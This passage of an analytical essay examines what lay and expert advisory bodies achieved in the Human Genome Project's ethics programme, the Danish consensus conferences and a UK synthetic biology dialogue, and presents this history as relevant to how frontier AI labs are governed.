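# Lay members in the governance of large science programmes: what they decided, and what it implies for frontier AI labs

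## Who sat on these bodies and what power they had

Since the late 1980s, several large science programmes have created bodies to advise on the ethics, risks or direction of research, and some of these bodies have included members of the public with no training in the science. Three well-documented cases are the ethics programme of the Human Genome Project in the United States, the consensus conferences of the Danish Board of Technology, and the dialogues supported by Sciencewise, a British government programme, including one on synthetic biology. Their record is relevant to the newer question of whether lay people should have a say in frontier AI labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, and if so, what kind.

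None of the three was a steering committee on which citizens and scientists shared control. The American group began in 1989 with seven specialists. The Danish panels consisted entirely of lay people, but they only wrote advice. In the British dialogue, members of the public attended workshops while two separate committees of professionals and interest groups guided the project.

A lay member is someone who takes part without professional expertise in the science or in its ethics, law or policy. An expert takes part because of such expertise, so a philosopher on a genetics committee is an expert even if they know little biology. A stakeholder represents an organised interest, such as an industry, a patient group or a campaign, and is not a lay member. A mixed body is any committee, panel or dialogue in which experts and lay people consider the same question together.

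### The ethics group of the Human Genome Project

The Human Genome Project set out to map and sequence all human genetic information. Two federal agencies, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Department of Energy, ran the American effort, which planners expected to take 15 years and cost about $3 billion, according to a study for the Institute of Medicine (Hanna 1995). James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, became head of NIH's genome office in October 1988. At the press conference announcing his appointment, he called for "real money" to examine how genetic knowledge would affect privacy. Politics also played a part. Members of Congress were already worried about discrimination by insurers and employers, and when the Department of Energy hesitated to pay for ethics, Watson warned that "Congress will chop your head off". The resulting programme was called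 ELSI, for ethical, legal and social implications. It received 3 per cent of the genome budget and, by the mid-1990s, 5 per cent of NIH's share.

Most of that money went to academic researchers as grants. Alongside the grants programme was a small working group, which NIH's advisory committee for the project created in January 1989 and which first met formally that September. According to the ELSI Working Group's *Report of the Working Group on Ethical, Legal and Social Issues* (1989), the group was "intentionally small" so that it could bring in others as needed. Nancy Wexler, who taught neurology and psychiatry at Columbia University and led the Hereditary Disease Foundation, chaired it. She was an expert and, arguably, a stakeholder. The other six members came from genetics, law and ethics. Hanna could not establish how NIH had picked them, though one member recalled that Watson had pushed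 for Jonathan Beckwith, a molecular biologist sceptical of the whole project.

Disability and genetic disease organisations repeatedly asked for seats. The group responded by inviting as many outsiders to each meeting as it had members. Most of these guests were specialists rather than lay people. Human Genome News' *Nine Specialists Participate in First ELSI Workshop* (1990) lists fields such as law, sociology, insurance, labour and journalism. The group planned town meetings to explain the project to the general public and collect their questions and concerns.

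The ELSI working group had little formal power. Federal rules treat working groups as temporary, so everyone except Wexler was a consultant whom the genome centre's director could dismiss at will. A 1990 organisation chart in Human Genome News, the project's newsletter, places the group below the agencies' advisory committees, which received its recommendations. Other reviewers chose the grants. When a congressman asked in 1991 how a legislative proposal from ELSI would reach Congress, NIH's director, Bernadine Healy, said it would go up through the health department, its assistant secretary and its secretary to the White House. Hanna judged that the group had "no authority to affect policy". Thomas Murray, one of its members, denied in 1992 that experts in medicine, ethics or law had the standing to decide such matters for the public. The group lasted, with a somewhat broader membership,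 until 1997.

### The Danish consensus conference

The Danish Board of Technology was a small public office with no science programme of its own. The Danish Parliament founded it in 1986, during the public controversy over biotechnology and information technology described in Horst and Irwin's *Nations at Ease with Radical Knowledge* (2010). Its job was to spread knowledge about technology, support Parliament's work and inform public debate, according to EPTA's *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions*. It remained a public body until 2012. Its governors were largely stakeholders. The research minister appointed the chair and three members directly and filled the other seven seats on the recommendation of employers, unions, local authorities, research councils and similar bodies, according to Heierbacher's *The Danish Board of Technology*. Each year the governors chose six or seven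 topics from well over 100 suggestions.

Its best-known method was the consensus conference, which it first held in 1987 on gene technology in industry and agriculture. *Lay Citizen Deliberations* (Hendriks 2005) traces the idea to a 1977 American format in which experts assessed medical technologies; the Danes put lay people on the panel instead.

Participedia's *Participatory Consensus Conferences* (2010) describes how the Board selected a lay panel. The Board invited a random sample of 2,000 people, and those who wanted to take part wrote a letter about themselves and their motives. Staff drew up a list of 120 to 150 applicants who differed in age, sex, education, occupation and region, then cut it to a panel of about 14. The invitations were random, but the panel included only people motivated enough to apply, and the Board made the final choice.

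The panel then met for two preparatory weekends to learn the subject and write the questions it wanted experts to answer. *Scenario workshops and consensus conferences* (Andersen and Jæger, 1999) describes this as the citizens setting the agenda, and it is the feature that most separates the format from an ordinary consultation. Organisers could still influence the panel through their choice of reading and witnesses, so the format usually includes an oversight committee, whose members disagree about the technology, to vet the background material and the recruitment (*Consensus Conferences*).

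The conference took four days and was open to the public. Experts answered the panel's questions on the first day. On the second, the panel and the audience questioned them further, and the panel then spent the rest of that day and the next writing its report. On the last morning it read the report aloud to the experts, the audience and the press. *The Danish Consensus Conference* (2026) describes the aim as a shared understanding reached through discussion; the panel did not settle disagreements by majority vote. According to the method text on the Co-Intelligence Institute's website, the conference lasted three days rather than four, and experts could correct factual errors at the reading but could not change the panel's opinions. The report then went to members of Parliament.

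### The UK dialogue on synthetic biology

Synthetic biology uses engineering methods to build biological parts or redesign organisms, in order to make drugs, fuels and other products. Its main public funders in Britain were two research councils, BBSRC for biotechnology and the life sciences and EPSRC for engineering and the physical sciences. *Synthetic biology dialogue Interim evaluation report* (Grant and Williams, 2010) traces the public dialogue on the field back to 2006, when a BBSRC panel on science and society formed a subgroup on synthetic biology. The subgroup commissioned a study, published in 2008, that prompted a debate at EPSRC, whose own panel liked the idea of consulting the public early but saw considerable risks in it. EPSRC's chief executive eventually proposed a joint project, and Sciencewise, which helps government departments and agencies commission public dialogues,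 agreed to pay part of the cost.

A steering group of scientists, social scientists, engagement specialists and officials met in 2009 and spent its first few meetings working out what the dialogue was for. A smaller commissioning group then chose the research agency TNS-BMRB as contractor. A larger oversight group, which included campaigning organisations, reviewed the workshop materials. There had been a call to include religious representatives, but none joined.

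The contractor first interviewed 41 stakeholders and specialists by telephone, asking, among other things, what lessons they drew from the controversy over genetically modified food. It then recruited 160 members of the public in London, Llandudno, Newcastle and Edinburgh, in sixteen groups of ten. It set quotas for sex, age, social class and faith, and selected some groups for their attitudes to the environment or their involvement in community life. Participants received £45 for the first workshop, £85 for the second and £90 for the third (TNS-BMRB, 2010). Scientists and social scientists who came to speak received £500. Attendance fell from 152 to 138 to 130 over the three workshops by the evaluators' count, which corrects slightly lower figures from the contractor.

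The first workshop, on a weekday evening, covered science and technology in general, with synthetic biology as the last item. At the second, a full day at the weekend, a scientist and a social scientist gave talks, actors performed four viewpoints drawn from the contractor's interviews, and the groups discussed who should fund and regulate the field. At the third, also a full day, participants in each location considered three of four possible uses (medicine, energy, food crops and cleaning up pollution) and plotted the risks of each against its benefits. Eight participants, two from each location, later came back to check the findings. TNS-BMRB wrote the report and published it in June 2010.

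A British participant had less control over the result than a Danish panellist. The steering group set the aims, and the contractor ran the discussion from prepared guides and wrote up the result. But the dialogue included about ten times as many people, many of whom would never have applied by letter.

| | ELSI Working Group (1989) | Danish consensus conference | UK synthetic biology dialogue (2009–10) |
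|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Seven specialists in genetics, law, ethics and related fields | About 14 lay people, with experts as witnesses | 160 members of the public; separate steering group (11) and oversight group (18) |
| Who chose them | NIH's genome leadership, on unclear criteria | The Board, from people who answered a random mailing | The contractor, by quota; the two groups formed by invitation and nomination |
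| Who set the question | The group drew up its own topics within a remit from the advisory committee | The governors picked the topic; the panel wrote the questions | The steering group set the aims; the contractor ran the discussions |
| Budget | 3 per cent of the genome budget for the whole ELSI programme, mostly grants | No separate figure; the Board's subsidy for all its work was about 13 million kroner a year ($1.7 million) | £334,000, of which Sciencewise paid £234,000 |
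| Output | Research topics, workshops, recommendations | A report in the panel's own words | A report in the contractor's words |
| Who took the final decision | NIH and the Department of Energy on research; Congress and federal agencies on law | Parliament and ministers | The two research councils on funding; regulators on safety |

The British budget comes from Participedia's *UK Public Dialogue on Synthetic Biology*. A stakeholder whom the evaluators later interviewed spoke of more than £400,000.

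### Advice and binding power

A decision-maker may ignore the conclusions of an advisory body. A body with binding power can permit, refuse or attach conditions, and others must comply. Under a duty to respond, which falls between the two, the decision-maker may reject advice but must publicly explain why.

All three bodies were advisory. Britain came closest to having a duty to respond. Participants feared that the councils would ignore them, and TNS-BMRB's *Synthetic Biology Dialogue* concluded that the councils had a duty to reply and to explain how they had met the public's conditions, but this was a contractor's opinion and not binding. The councils' stated objective was only a "meaningful route to potentially influence policy makers". In October 2010 their chief executives sent participants a joint letter with their planned responses, which was more than the project's terms required.

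### How to tell whether advice made a difference

A body without binding power can still influence decisions if the people who hold that power act on its advice. These decisions concern either research direction (which questions, methods or applications receive funding or attention) or risk (whether, or under what safeguards, research or its use may go ahead). Decisions of both kinds often match the advice for unrelated reasons, so we need to ask four questions about each case.

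1. Is there a recorded decision? A law, a minute, a funding call or a budget line will do. A participant's impression that officials were listening will not.
2. Did it follow the advice in time? Heierbacher notes that some of the Danish Board's reports reached Parliament a few months after it had already decided.
3. Does it differ from what the decision-maker already planned? Grant and Gardiner (2011), in *Synthetic biology dialogue Follow up evaluation report*, counted EPSRC's work on responsible innovation among the outcomes of the dialogue, but acknowledged that this work was under way beforehand.
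4. Is there a rival explanation, such as an election, an accident, a lawsuit, a shortage of money or pressure from industry?

The answers lead to one of three verdicts. The body *changed the decision* if a recorded decision came after the advice, moved towards it, departed from the existing plan, and has no other explanation that fits equally well. It *shaped the terms* if the main decision would have been the same without it, but a particular safeguard, condition or procedure meets those four criteria. Otherwise, it had *no traceable effect*.

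The last verdict does not establish that the advice had no effect. Advice can change how officials think without leaving a written record, and its effects can take a long time to appear. One stakeholder told Grant and Gardiner that the British dialogue could properly be rated only in 25 years. Horst and Irwin object to judging such exercises by their policy impact alone, because public deliberation also helps to build institutions and a national identity. They may well be right, but those benefits are separate from whether a grant or a safety rule came out differently.

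An invented case shows how the verdicts work. Suppose a government agency funds research on brain implants, and its draft plan in January includes implants meant for healthy people. In March a lay panel advises the agency to stop funding that work. If the agency's board votes in June to cut it, and nothing else that spring explains the cut, the panel changed the decision. If the board keeps the work but now requires every team to pay for removing a device whenever a volunteer asks, and that condition is in the panel's report but not in the January draft, the panel shaped the terms. If the January draft had already dropped the work to save money, the verdict is "no traceable effect", even though the panel got what it asked for.

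## Four views of what lay members achieve

The people who ran, studied or opposed these bodies have disagreed for more than thirty years about what lay members achieve. Some think lay members change decisions. Others think they mainly lend legitimacy to decisions that others have already made. A third group thinks they have real influence, but indirectly. A fourth thinks they should not steer research or risk at all. This fourth view is mostly about what ought to happen, while the other three are about what does happen, so a person can believe that lay panels change decisions and wish that they didn't.

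Much of the American argument was about ethicists and campaigners on public money, and it applies to lay members only in part.

### Lay people change decisions

On many policy questions, the science is uncertain and experts dispute it. Fixdal (1997), in *Consensus conferences as 'extended peer groups'*, took up the argument that policy therefore needs a wider group of reviewers, made up of citizens whom the decision affects and who may criticise the science itself. The Danish consensus conference was one way to organise such a group. Fixdal admitted that it was unclear who counted as affected.

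The Danish Board of Technology had a more openly political aim. According to Seifert (2006), in *Local steps in an international career*, the Board designed its conferences to foster public debate, break the dominance of experts and raise the status of the "ordinary citizen". The Board assumed that people without training could reach sensible conclusions about a technical subject if they had time, good information and witnesses of their own choosing, and that they would ask questions specialists had stopped asking.

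In 2005 a jury of twenty randomly chosen people from Halifax, in Britain, spent five months considering nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at very small scales. openDemocracy's *Small talk*, by James Wilsdon of the think tank Demos, reports that the jurors saw promise in healthcare and renewable energy, and wanted better labelling and safety testing of manufactured nanoparticles. One juror, a businessman, had the impression that the scientists didn't know where the research was going. Above all, the jurors wanted the public to have more say in its direction.

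In a speech the same year, Wilsdon (2005) gave three reasons for involving the public. Scientists should take account of the values of the taxpayers who fund much of their work. Early involvement can prevent later conflict like the one over genetically modified (GM) crops. And public knowledge can improve the science itself. The last two reasons lead to different expectations, because an exercise can prevent conflict without changing any plans but can improve the science only if some plans change.

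Sciencewise says it expects its dialogues to lead to change, and its director, Weeks (2026), writes in *Sciencewise* that each one must have a clear link to a policy decision and a known audience for the results. Her strongest example is mitochondrial donation, a form of IVF that uses genetic material from a third person to prevent an inherited disease. In 2012 the fertility regulator heard from more than 1,000 members of the public and almost 2,000 stakeholders, and the technique became legal in 2015. Weeks credits the dialogue with bringing out ethical concerns that the regulations could then address. *National government*, by Involve, a British organisation that promotes public participation, credits another dialogue with influencing drone safety rules. Both accounts come from people who promote the method, and neither describes what the regulators had planned beforehand.

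The boldest version came from Robert Winston, a fertility specialist and member of the House of Lords. In Times Higher Education's *Critics lambast Winston's ideas* (2003), he called on scientists to "hand back the science to society". He thought they should abide by public opinion on GM crops even where it contradicted the evidence. Winston later became a public champion for Sciencewise and told Science in Parliament (2008) that he wanted it to involve people with little influence, such as those without higher education.

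### They lend legitimacy to decisions that others have made

American sceptics reached this view before ELSI had produced anything. The Council for Responsible Genetics, a public interest group with roots in the 1970s dispute over splicing genes between species, shared ELSI's concerns but announced that it would not ask NIH for money, so that its views would stay independent. Juengst, who ran NIH's ELSI branch from 1990 to 1994, describes this in *Self-Critical Federal Science?* (1996). He also cites Ruth Hubbard and Elijah Wald's book *Exploding the Gene Myth* (1993) for the suspicion that the programme was a smokescreen of ethics or, worse, a way to buy off critics who might otherwise make trouble.

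On this argument, funding can influence scholars without bribery, because a scholar who hopes for another grant has a reason to study how doctors should use genetic tests and less reason to ask whether the public should pay for the genome project at all. The programme's remit also discouraged that question. Two early grantees, George Annas and Sherman Elias, listed research priorities but did not rank what they called perhaps the most important question, whether the project should go ahead at that time. They reasoned that the project could not properly fund an independent judgement of its own worth. Juengst agreed that ELSI took the value of genome research for granted.

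Juengst denied that the money silenced anyone. Researchers outside government chose their own topics. NIH cancelled one conference grant that reviewers had approved, but reinstated it after a national controversy. Grantees published critical work on the project, including Dorothy Nelkin's study of the metaphors that genome scientists used to promote it. One geneticist called ELSI the only federal science programme he had seen "that feeds the dogs that bite it". Juengst also pointed out that Congress voted on the budget every year, so persuasive critics could in principle have ended the project. This is decent evidence that grantees could write what they liked, but it does not address the sceptics' other worry, that the project could fund critical books and carry on unchanged.

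In Britain the sociologist Brian Wynne traced the problem to the way scientific and political leaders imagine the public. He argued that since the Second World War they have seen it first as passive, then as a threat because it understood too little science, and since about 2000 as a political threat for the state to control. Throughout, he said, they have denied that scientific programmes contain value choices of their own. If he is right, a dialogue can collect people's worries about side effects without ever addressing the purpose of the research. Wilsdon, an advocate of dialogue, made much the same complaint in openDemocracy. He also quoted the government's ten-year science strategy, which called for early debate so that new technologies would not be "held back by public scepticism".

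Smallman (2017), in *Science to the rescue or contingent progress?*, examined whether public views had influenced policy. She compared 18 reports of British public dialogues from 2002 to 2011, on subjects from stem cells to geoengineering, with 12 expert reports and 11 government documents on similar subjects. Software grouped words that tended to occur together, and Smallman interpreted the groups. Members of the public treated risks and ethical problems as part of a technology, inseparable from its benefits and hard to predict. Experts treated them as a separate matter that more research could settle, as did the government documents. She concluded that public perspectives had "very little impact on policy".

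Her evidence is strong on how officials think but weaker on what they decided. All the texts are edited summaries, and a department could adopt a safeguard proposed by a public panel but describe it in the usual language of risk management.

Seifert examines when governments turn to lay panels. Biotechnology was the topic of about 22 per cent of consensus conferences in Denmark but 58 per cent of those in countries that had copied the format from Denmark. Most of the countries that chose the topic had a public sensitive to it or a recent conflict over it. Seifert warns against inferring a simple cause, but the pattern is consistent with governments wanting help with public opposition. He also quotes the social scientist Steve Rayner, who complained that organisers and their sympathisers carry out almost all the evaluations.

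Participants' satisfaction shows little about what lay members achieve. *CRISPR, APGAR and Cancer Screening* points out that public engagement may educate people and make them more willing to adopt a technology, but that officials could get the same benefits by only pretending to listen. This objection applies to Weeks's account of mitochondrial donation, since she also credits the dialogue with making the technique more acceptable.

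### Influence through networks, norms and debate

Juengst accepted that the ELSI programme had no authority to make policy, but thought its critics were looking for influence in the wrong place. He called the programme an "un-commission". It funded a changing network of scholars, clinicians and patients' groups to keep working on the same problems, each trying to influence whichever institution they knew, whereas a commission has members, a remit and usually an end date. The programme would produce a body of knowledge and a community of people, "professional and lay", able to use it.

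He preferred this because he thought commissions are captive to politics while they last and miss whatever lies outside their remit, whereas grantees keep watching for as long as their funding lasts. He compared the task to a civil rights campaign, in which committed and well-informed groups have to grow before the major laws can change. His best example was federal guidance on genetic research with families, which began with questions from scientists and members of patients' support groups at a 1991 conference, although the topic was not on the working group's list of priorities.

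Juengst was defending a programme he had run, and his essay opposed the course set by Francis Collins, Watson's successor as head of the genome centre, who wanted the working group to act more like an ordinary commission. But he also had a fair point about the other side's motives. Most of those who complained that ELSI had no route into policy were campaigning for a new national ethics body, and it helped their case if ELSI looked inadequate.

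Joss (1998) gives the Danish version of this view in *Danish consensus conferences as a model of participatory technology assessment*. He surveyed members of the Danish Parliament by post, interviewed some of them, and reported a poll of the public. He concluded that participation should help representative institutions to assess technology, not replace their judgement. He also thought it more likely to work where it connects with "a strong and articulate civil society". On this account, the same format would achieve less in a country without unions, campaigners or journalists to take up a panel's report. Seifert's account of Austria suggests that institutions must also be open to the public. Austria had many environmental groups and an occasionally powerful protest culture, but its officials drafted laws in seclusion, and employers and unions bargained behind closed doors.

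Wilsdon partly shares this view. By 2005 he thought that formats such as citizens' juries had received too much attention and the habits of scientists too little. He noted that doctoral students at many leading British universities took compulsory courses on attracting venture capital but learned nothing about the social effects of technology.

Almost any later reform can be counted as an example of indirect influence. The claim that lay members have such influence is testable only if the influence can be traced, for example through a named person who carried an idea from the panel to the ministry or a passage that reappears in a regulation. Smallman's results are stronger evidence against this claim than against the claim that lay people sometimes change a particular decision. If years of dialogue had changed how officials think, their documents should have begun to resemble the public's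 reports, but in her material they resembled the experts'. Pallett (2015), who studied learning in and around Sciencewise, likewise found that two decades of public participation had failed to bring about "broader changes in organisational and political cultures".

### Lay people should not steer research or risk

When Watson explained ELSI to the directors of the NIH institutes in June 1990, a senior official asked why he wanted to subsidise "the vacuous pronunciamentos of self-styled 'ethicists'". Watson replied that the public was already concerned. The official asked why he would want to increase that concern and publicise it.

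He was criticising ethicists, but the objection applies at least as well to public meetings. Attention takes money from research and may alarm people about problems that doctors could handle quietly. Doctors already gave patients uncertain or unwelcome results from HIV and cholesterol tests without a special ethics programme. Juengst conceded that genetic tests posed few new kinds of problem, but thought they needed special care because people believe that genes define who they are and predict their future, and because earlier programmes, from forced sterilisation to sickle-cell screening, had done harm.

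The fullest case against lay involvement is Lewis Wolpert's reply to Winston, *Do not pander to the public's 'distrust' of science or exaggerate it*. Wolpert, a biologist at University College London, distinguished science, which describes how the world is and has "zero ethical content", from technology, which changes the world. He argued that the public could contribute nothing to science and could not even help choose which areas to investigate, because that takes specialised knowledge. He cited a survey in which about 30 per cent of Europeans thought that ordinary tomatoes contained no genes. He accepted that a few questions, such as research on human embryos, concerned everyone, but thought Parliament should settle them. He considered it mere tokenism to put lay members on committees that set research priorities.

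Dick Taverne, a Liberal Democrat peer who chaired the pressure group Sense About Science, made a related argument in the House of Lords in December 2003, saying that science is no more "a democratic activity" than art is (Hansard 2003). He also complained that the supposedly lay members of the Agriculture and Environment Biotechnology Commission, a government advisory body, included the chairs of Greenpeace and the Soil Association, whom he considered ideological opponents of GM crops. In the terms used here they were stakeholders, so his complaint is an argument against giving campaigners seats meant for the public. A random draw like the one in Halifax would address it.

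Wilsdon said that Taverne was attacking a straw man, since nobody wanted a referendum on whether the Earth goes round the Sun. That was true of Wilsdon, but Winston had come quite close to wanting a referendum on GM crops. Colin Blakemore, head of the Medical Research Council, worried about settling such questions by vote, because lobby groups sway public opinion and it shifts over time. He asked whether Winston would accept a poll on embryo research in which only 30 per cent of people voted.

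Robert May, a former government chief scientific adviser, gave the best answer to Wolpert in the same Lords debate. May agreed that scientific facts limit the available choices, but said that science has "no special voice in making the choices", which usually rest on values. He added that, in European polls, people who know more about science tend to worry more about it, so ignorance cannot fully explain public doubts. Choosing a research area may also take more than specialised knowledge. Specialists can best judge whether a line of work is feasible, but whether a disease deserves more money than a crop depends partly on what people care about.

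Wolpert's appeal to Parliament is harder to dismiss. Most members of Parliament are not scientists either, so his objection is to people without a mandate, and a dozen citizens picked by an agency's staff do not have one. Joss, who thought well of the Danish panels, also held that they should not take over Parliament's role.

### Where the views part

The views make different predictions on five points, and the evidence for each point differs.

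ELSI raises the question of whether a body can change the agency that funds it. The clearest evidence that it can would be a recorded decision by NIH to delay, drop or attach conditions to its own genome research against its scientists' wishes. A rule that began with a grantee or a conference would support Juengst's idea of an un-commission. If ELSI led only to rules for insurers, employers and doctors, Hubbard and Wald's suspicion would look well founded, at least about the project's own conduct. The official who objected to the publicity would need to show that it did harm, for instance by frightening people away from useful tests.

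Commitments are easy to keep until a competitor appears. We can test whether they last by comparing a safeguard that a programme adopted in calmer times with what its laboratories did once they were in a hurry. If scientists kept a burdensome safeguard without being forced to, that would be good evidence that advice had become a norm. If they quietly dropped it, that would suggest it had mainly served to reassure people. If they kept it only because a regulator enforced it, binding power would explain the result. If the safeguard slowed valuable work while protecting nobody, that would support Wolpert and Taverne's view.

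For the Danish panels, the question is whether lay members influence legislators. Members of Parliament may tell a survey that they found a report useful, but that is weak evidence, since they may only be being polite. A law that departed from the government's plan and followed an unusual recommendation from the panel would be strong evidence of influence. Joss's view requires only that members cite the report in debate or that campaigners use it to press them. Reports that arrive after the vote, or that ministers quote only where they agree, would favour the sceptics. Opponents of lay steering would look for a law that followed a panel's advice against sound evidence.

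Wilsdon and the British government both hoped that dialogue would work better if it came early, before people had committed money and careers to a technology. Drafts are the useful documents here, because they can reveal whether a funding call gained or lost a topic after the dialogue. Such a change would show an effect on research direction, especially if similar fields without a dialogue saw no such change. Wynne and Smallman would expect the list of topics to stay the same while spending on communication and risk research rose. If applicants and reviewers began asking new questions unprompted, that would be a sign of indirect influence. Taverne would point to any promising project that lost its funding because the public disliked how it sounded.

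Finally, the views differ on whether a vote matters. A Demos report, which Times Higher Education covered at its launch, proposed lay members for the research councils and warned that the public might otherwise reject new technologies. Yet in 2005 Wilsdon called such structures a "sideshow" beside the culture of science. Voting records can help to decide between these positions. Close votes decided by lay members would show that they had real power, and would let critics check whether the resulting decisions were worse or the seats had gone to campaigners. Unanimous votes are harder to interpret. Lay members may have deferred to the scientists, as Wolpert would expect, or the scientists may have rewritten their proposals beforehand because they expected to lose, which would be visible only in the earlier drafts.

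## What the Human Genome Project's ethics group changed

The ELSI Working Group continued after drawing up a list of topics for grants because Congress wanted results. At the 1990 budget hearings, Representative David Obey pressed Watson to explain what the programme would achieve, and Watson promised policy as well as research. According to Juengst, the group and some outside consultants then chose four priorities: the introduction of new genetic tests into medicine, the privacy of genetic information, discrimination by insurers and employers, and the education of professionals and the public. Watson urged the members to be "pro-active", and they agreed to design an initiative in each area.

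Three of these initiatives shaped the terms on which something went ahead, but none changed a decision outright. One of the three, on research with families, was never on the list of priorities.

| Initiative | Dates | Who paid | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials of carrier testing for cystic fibrosis | 1990–97 | ELSI grants, $1 million at the start | Shaped the terms |
| Task force on health insurance | 1991–93 | The two agencies' administrative budgets | No traceable effect |
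| Advice on disability law | 1991–95 | The two agencies' administrative budgets | Shaped the terms |
| Model law on genetic privacy | To 1995 | The Department of Energy's ELSI funds | No traceable effect |
| Public forums | To 1995 | ELSI grants, for all but one | No traceable effect |
| Guidance on research with families | 1991–93 | ELSI conference money and NIH offices | Shaped the terms |

### Testing for cystic fibrosis carriers

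Cystic fibrosis is a fatal inherited disease that develops only in children who inherit a faulty copy of the gene from each parent. Carriers have one faulty copy, are healthy, and usually don't know they have it. After geneticists identified the gene in 1989, laboratories could test for carriers, though the test at first found only about 70 per cent of them.

The Working Group saw this as a rehearsal for the many tests that the genome project would make possible. Opponents of routine screening wanted federally funded trials first, but other NIH institutes did not pay for them. Part of the difficulty was that people mostly used the results to make reproductive choices, including about abortion, which made the subject politically contentious (Karabin, Adsit-Morris and colleagues, 2024, *A conjunctural analysis of the origins of 'embedded ELSI'*).

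In September 1990 the group invited twelve experts to a workshop and then sent the genome centre's advisory committee a resolution asking the centre to take the lead. The centre called for applications in April 1991, and late that year it gave eight clinical research institutions a total of $1 million to start work in 1992. The researchers were to find out which ways of testing and counselling helped people understand their results and protected them from distress, stigma and discrimination.

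The trials had barely begun when the Office of Technology Assessment, Congress's research agency, published a report on the same subject in August 1992. It concluded that carrier testing was already entering ordinary practice and that Congress needed to do little beyond oversight and regulation. By early 1993 the price of the test had dropped sharply, it detected 90 to 95 per cent of carriers, and much of the argument had died down. Hanna expected the trials to contribute little to policy unless they produced surprising results.

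That judgement now looks too harsh. Joy Boyer and Jean McEwen, two later directors of the ELSI programme, write in *Addressing Ethical, Legal, and Social Implications (ELSI)* that NIH used the results, from seven studies by their count, at a 1997 consensus development conference, the kind of expert meeting that the Danes had adapted into their lay panels. The professional societies for obstetrics and for medical genetics then based their guidelines on the conference's recommendations.

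The cystic fibrosis trials came too late to affect whether doctors would offer carrier tests at all, but they left NIH with the practice of studying how a genetic test affects people and their families as well as whether it is accurate. The ELSI programme set up a second group of studies with the National Cancer Institute, on testing for cancer risk, and NIH's heart, mental health and child health institutes started similar research. These institutes would probably not have taken up the practice so soon on their own, since nobody else at NIH had been willing to fund the cystic fibrosis trials. Watson shares the credit with the ethics group, because he had pushed it to go beyond drawing up lists. ELSI paid for the trials from its own share of the budget, so they took no money from gene mapping.

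### Insurers and employers

In January 1991 the group set up a task force of insurers, corporate benefit managers, consumer and patient organisations and scholars. They were stakeholders and experts, not lay members in the strict sense. The task force's report, published in May 1993, argued that nothing would reliably prevent genetic discrimination as long as insurers could assess each customer's risk. It recommended that insurers stop using information about anyone's past, present or future health to refuse cover or set its price, and that everyone have a basic package of care. A frustrated genome scientist said that if the group wanted to reform health care, it should "let Hillary pay for it".

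Wexler briefed Hillary Clinton, who was chairing the White House task force on health care reform, at an awards dinner. Juengst reports that the administration put the recommendations into its 1993 health bill, which failed. Even if the bill had passed, the group could have claimed little credit for it, because Bill Clinton had campaigned on universal coverage before the group's task force reported. *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022) links the group's task force to a 1996 law that stopped group health insurers from treating a genetic test result alone as a pre-existing condition, and to the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008. The link is plausible, but members of Congress were worried about genetic discrimination before the group existed, and Dolan and colleagues do not trace any clause of either law to the task force.

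The group sent its advice on employment to a regulator, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, instead of to Congress. The commission was writing the detailed rules for the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990, which restricted the medical examinations that employers could require of job applicants. In April 1991 the group told the commission that the law should protect people from discrimination over their genes, including their chance of having a child with a genetic condition. It also asked for limits on medical examinations after a job offer and for protection of employees' genetic privacy. The commission replied but adopted none of these proposals, reasoning that a test for carrier status or future risk does not identify an existing disability.

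Hanna wrote while that refusal still stood, and she attributed it to the strength of the compromise that had produced the law. But the argument continued for three years among the commission, ELSI grantees, a Senate committee and the Justice Department, and by April 1995 the commission had accepted that the Act covered every kind of genetic test before employment. Congress would have passed the Act without the group, but the wider reading came after the group's advice, was closer to that advice, and reversed the commission's stated position. Whether the group deserves the credit depends on what the senators and the Justice Department would have done unprompted. Juengst says the group's letter started the negotiation, and he is the only witness to that, so "shaped the terms" is a fair verdict but the least secure of the three.

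The remaining initiatives achieved less. Researchers paid by the Department of Energy drafted a model law on genetic privacy, which reached the Maryland legislature as a bill in spring 1995 and was still under discussion when Juengst wrote. The public forums were meant to raise awareness and bring ordinary people's views into ELSI's planning. About twenty took place, in almost as many states, but the group ran only one, in Iowa City in 1993, and left the rest to local organisers with grants. Juengst describes the forums approvingly but names no topic that came out of them.

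### Research with families

The clearest change to the way scientists worked began with people outside the group. To find the gene behind an inherited disease, researchers collect blood and medical histories from many members of an extended family, often living in several states. The federal rules on human subjects dealt with individual volunteers and did not cover the problems of studying families. Scientists and patients' support groups raised these problems at the ELSI conference of February 1991, which Juengst took as his best example. Even the programme's broad list of topics for grant applications had left them out. Hanna places the first complaint at a Working Group workshop on privacy, so the group may at least have hosted the meeting where it was made.

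In June 1992 the American Association for the Advancement of Science used ELSI money to hold a second meeting, to find out how laboratories were coping. Each laboratory had its own rules and believed in them, but the rules conflicted. Some researchers asked a family member to recruit relatives, while others preferred to approach the relatives directly. They also disagreed about whether to alter a published family tree so that nobody could recognise the family, whether subjects should receive early and unreliable results, and what it meant for one person to withdraw from a study of a whole family.

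That October the genome centre and the NIH office that interprets the human-subjects rules convened geneticists, ethicists and ELSI grantees to write guidance. It appeared in 1993 as a new chapter in the handbook that the office supplied to every institutional review board. These committees must approve studies on human subjects at American research institutions. Johns Hopkins, the University of Utah and NIH's own hospital had already adopted stricter policies because of rumours that guidance was coming. An alliance of about two hundred patient organisations turned the chapter into a leaflet of questions for families to ask researchers.

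Gene hunting would have continued anyway, so the verdict is again "shaped the terms", but the evidence is better than for the disability law. A recorded document closely followed the advice, and the federal rules had been in force for about twenty years without anyone filling the gap. The document also placed a condition on genome research itself. The chapter was only guidance, but it went to committees that could refuse to let a study start, so researchers had reason to take it seriously even before it was published.

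A similar dispute followed over stored tissue. Researchers had long assumed that they could use old blood and tissue samples without asking the donors, provided the samples carried no names. In 1994 the ELSI programme and the Centers for Disease Control held a meeting on the question, where Boyer and McEwen describe the deliberations as "sometimes explosive". The recommendations, published in 1995, required researchers to get new consent from donors or obtain a waiver. Many scientists protested that this would cost money and slow research, but Boyer and McEwen write that the recommendations were eventually adopted and became the basis of many present-day consent procedures. They add that opinion also changed because it became much easier to identify a person from unnamed DNA.

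The lay contribution came from support-group members, who were stakeholders because they represented organised patients. Their advantage was that they knew what it was like to be studied. No citizens' panel was involved, and no member of the Working Group had proposed the subject.

### What the group could not touch

Juengst himself observed that all four official priorities lay "downstream" of the genome project, in what insurers, employers, doctors and teachers would do with the results. The family guidance and some 1996 advice on DNA donors did reach the laboratories, but the group could not influence three larger matters.

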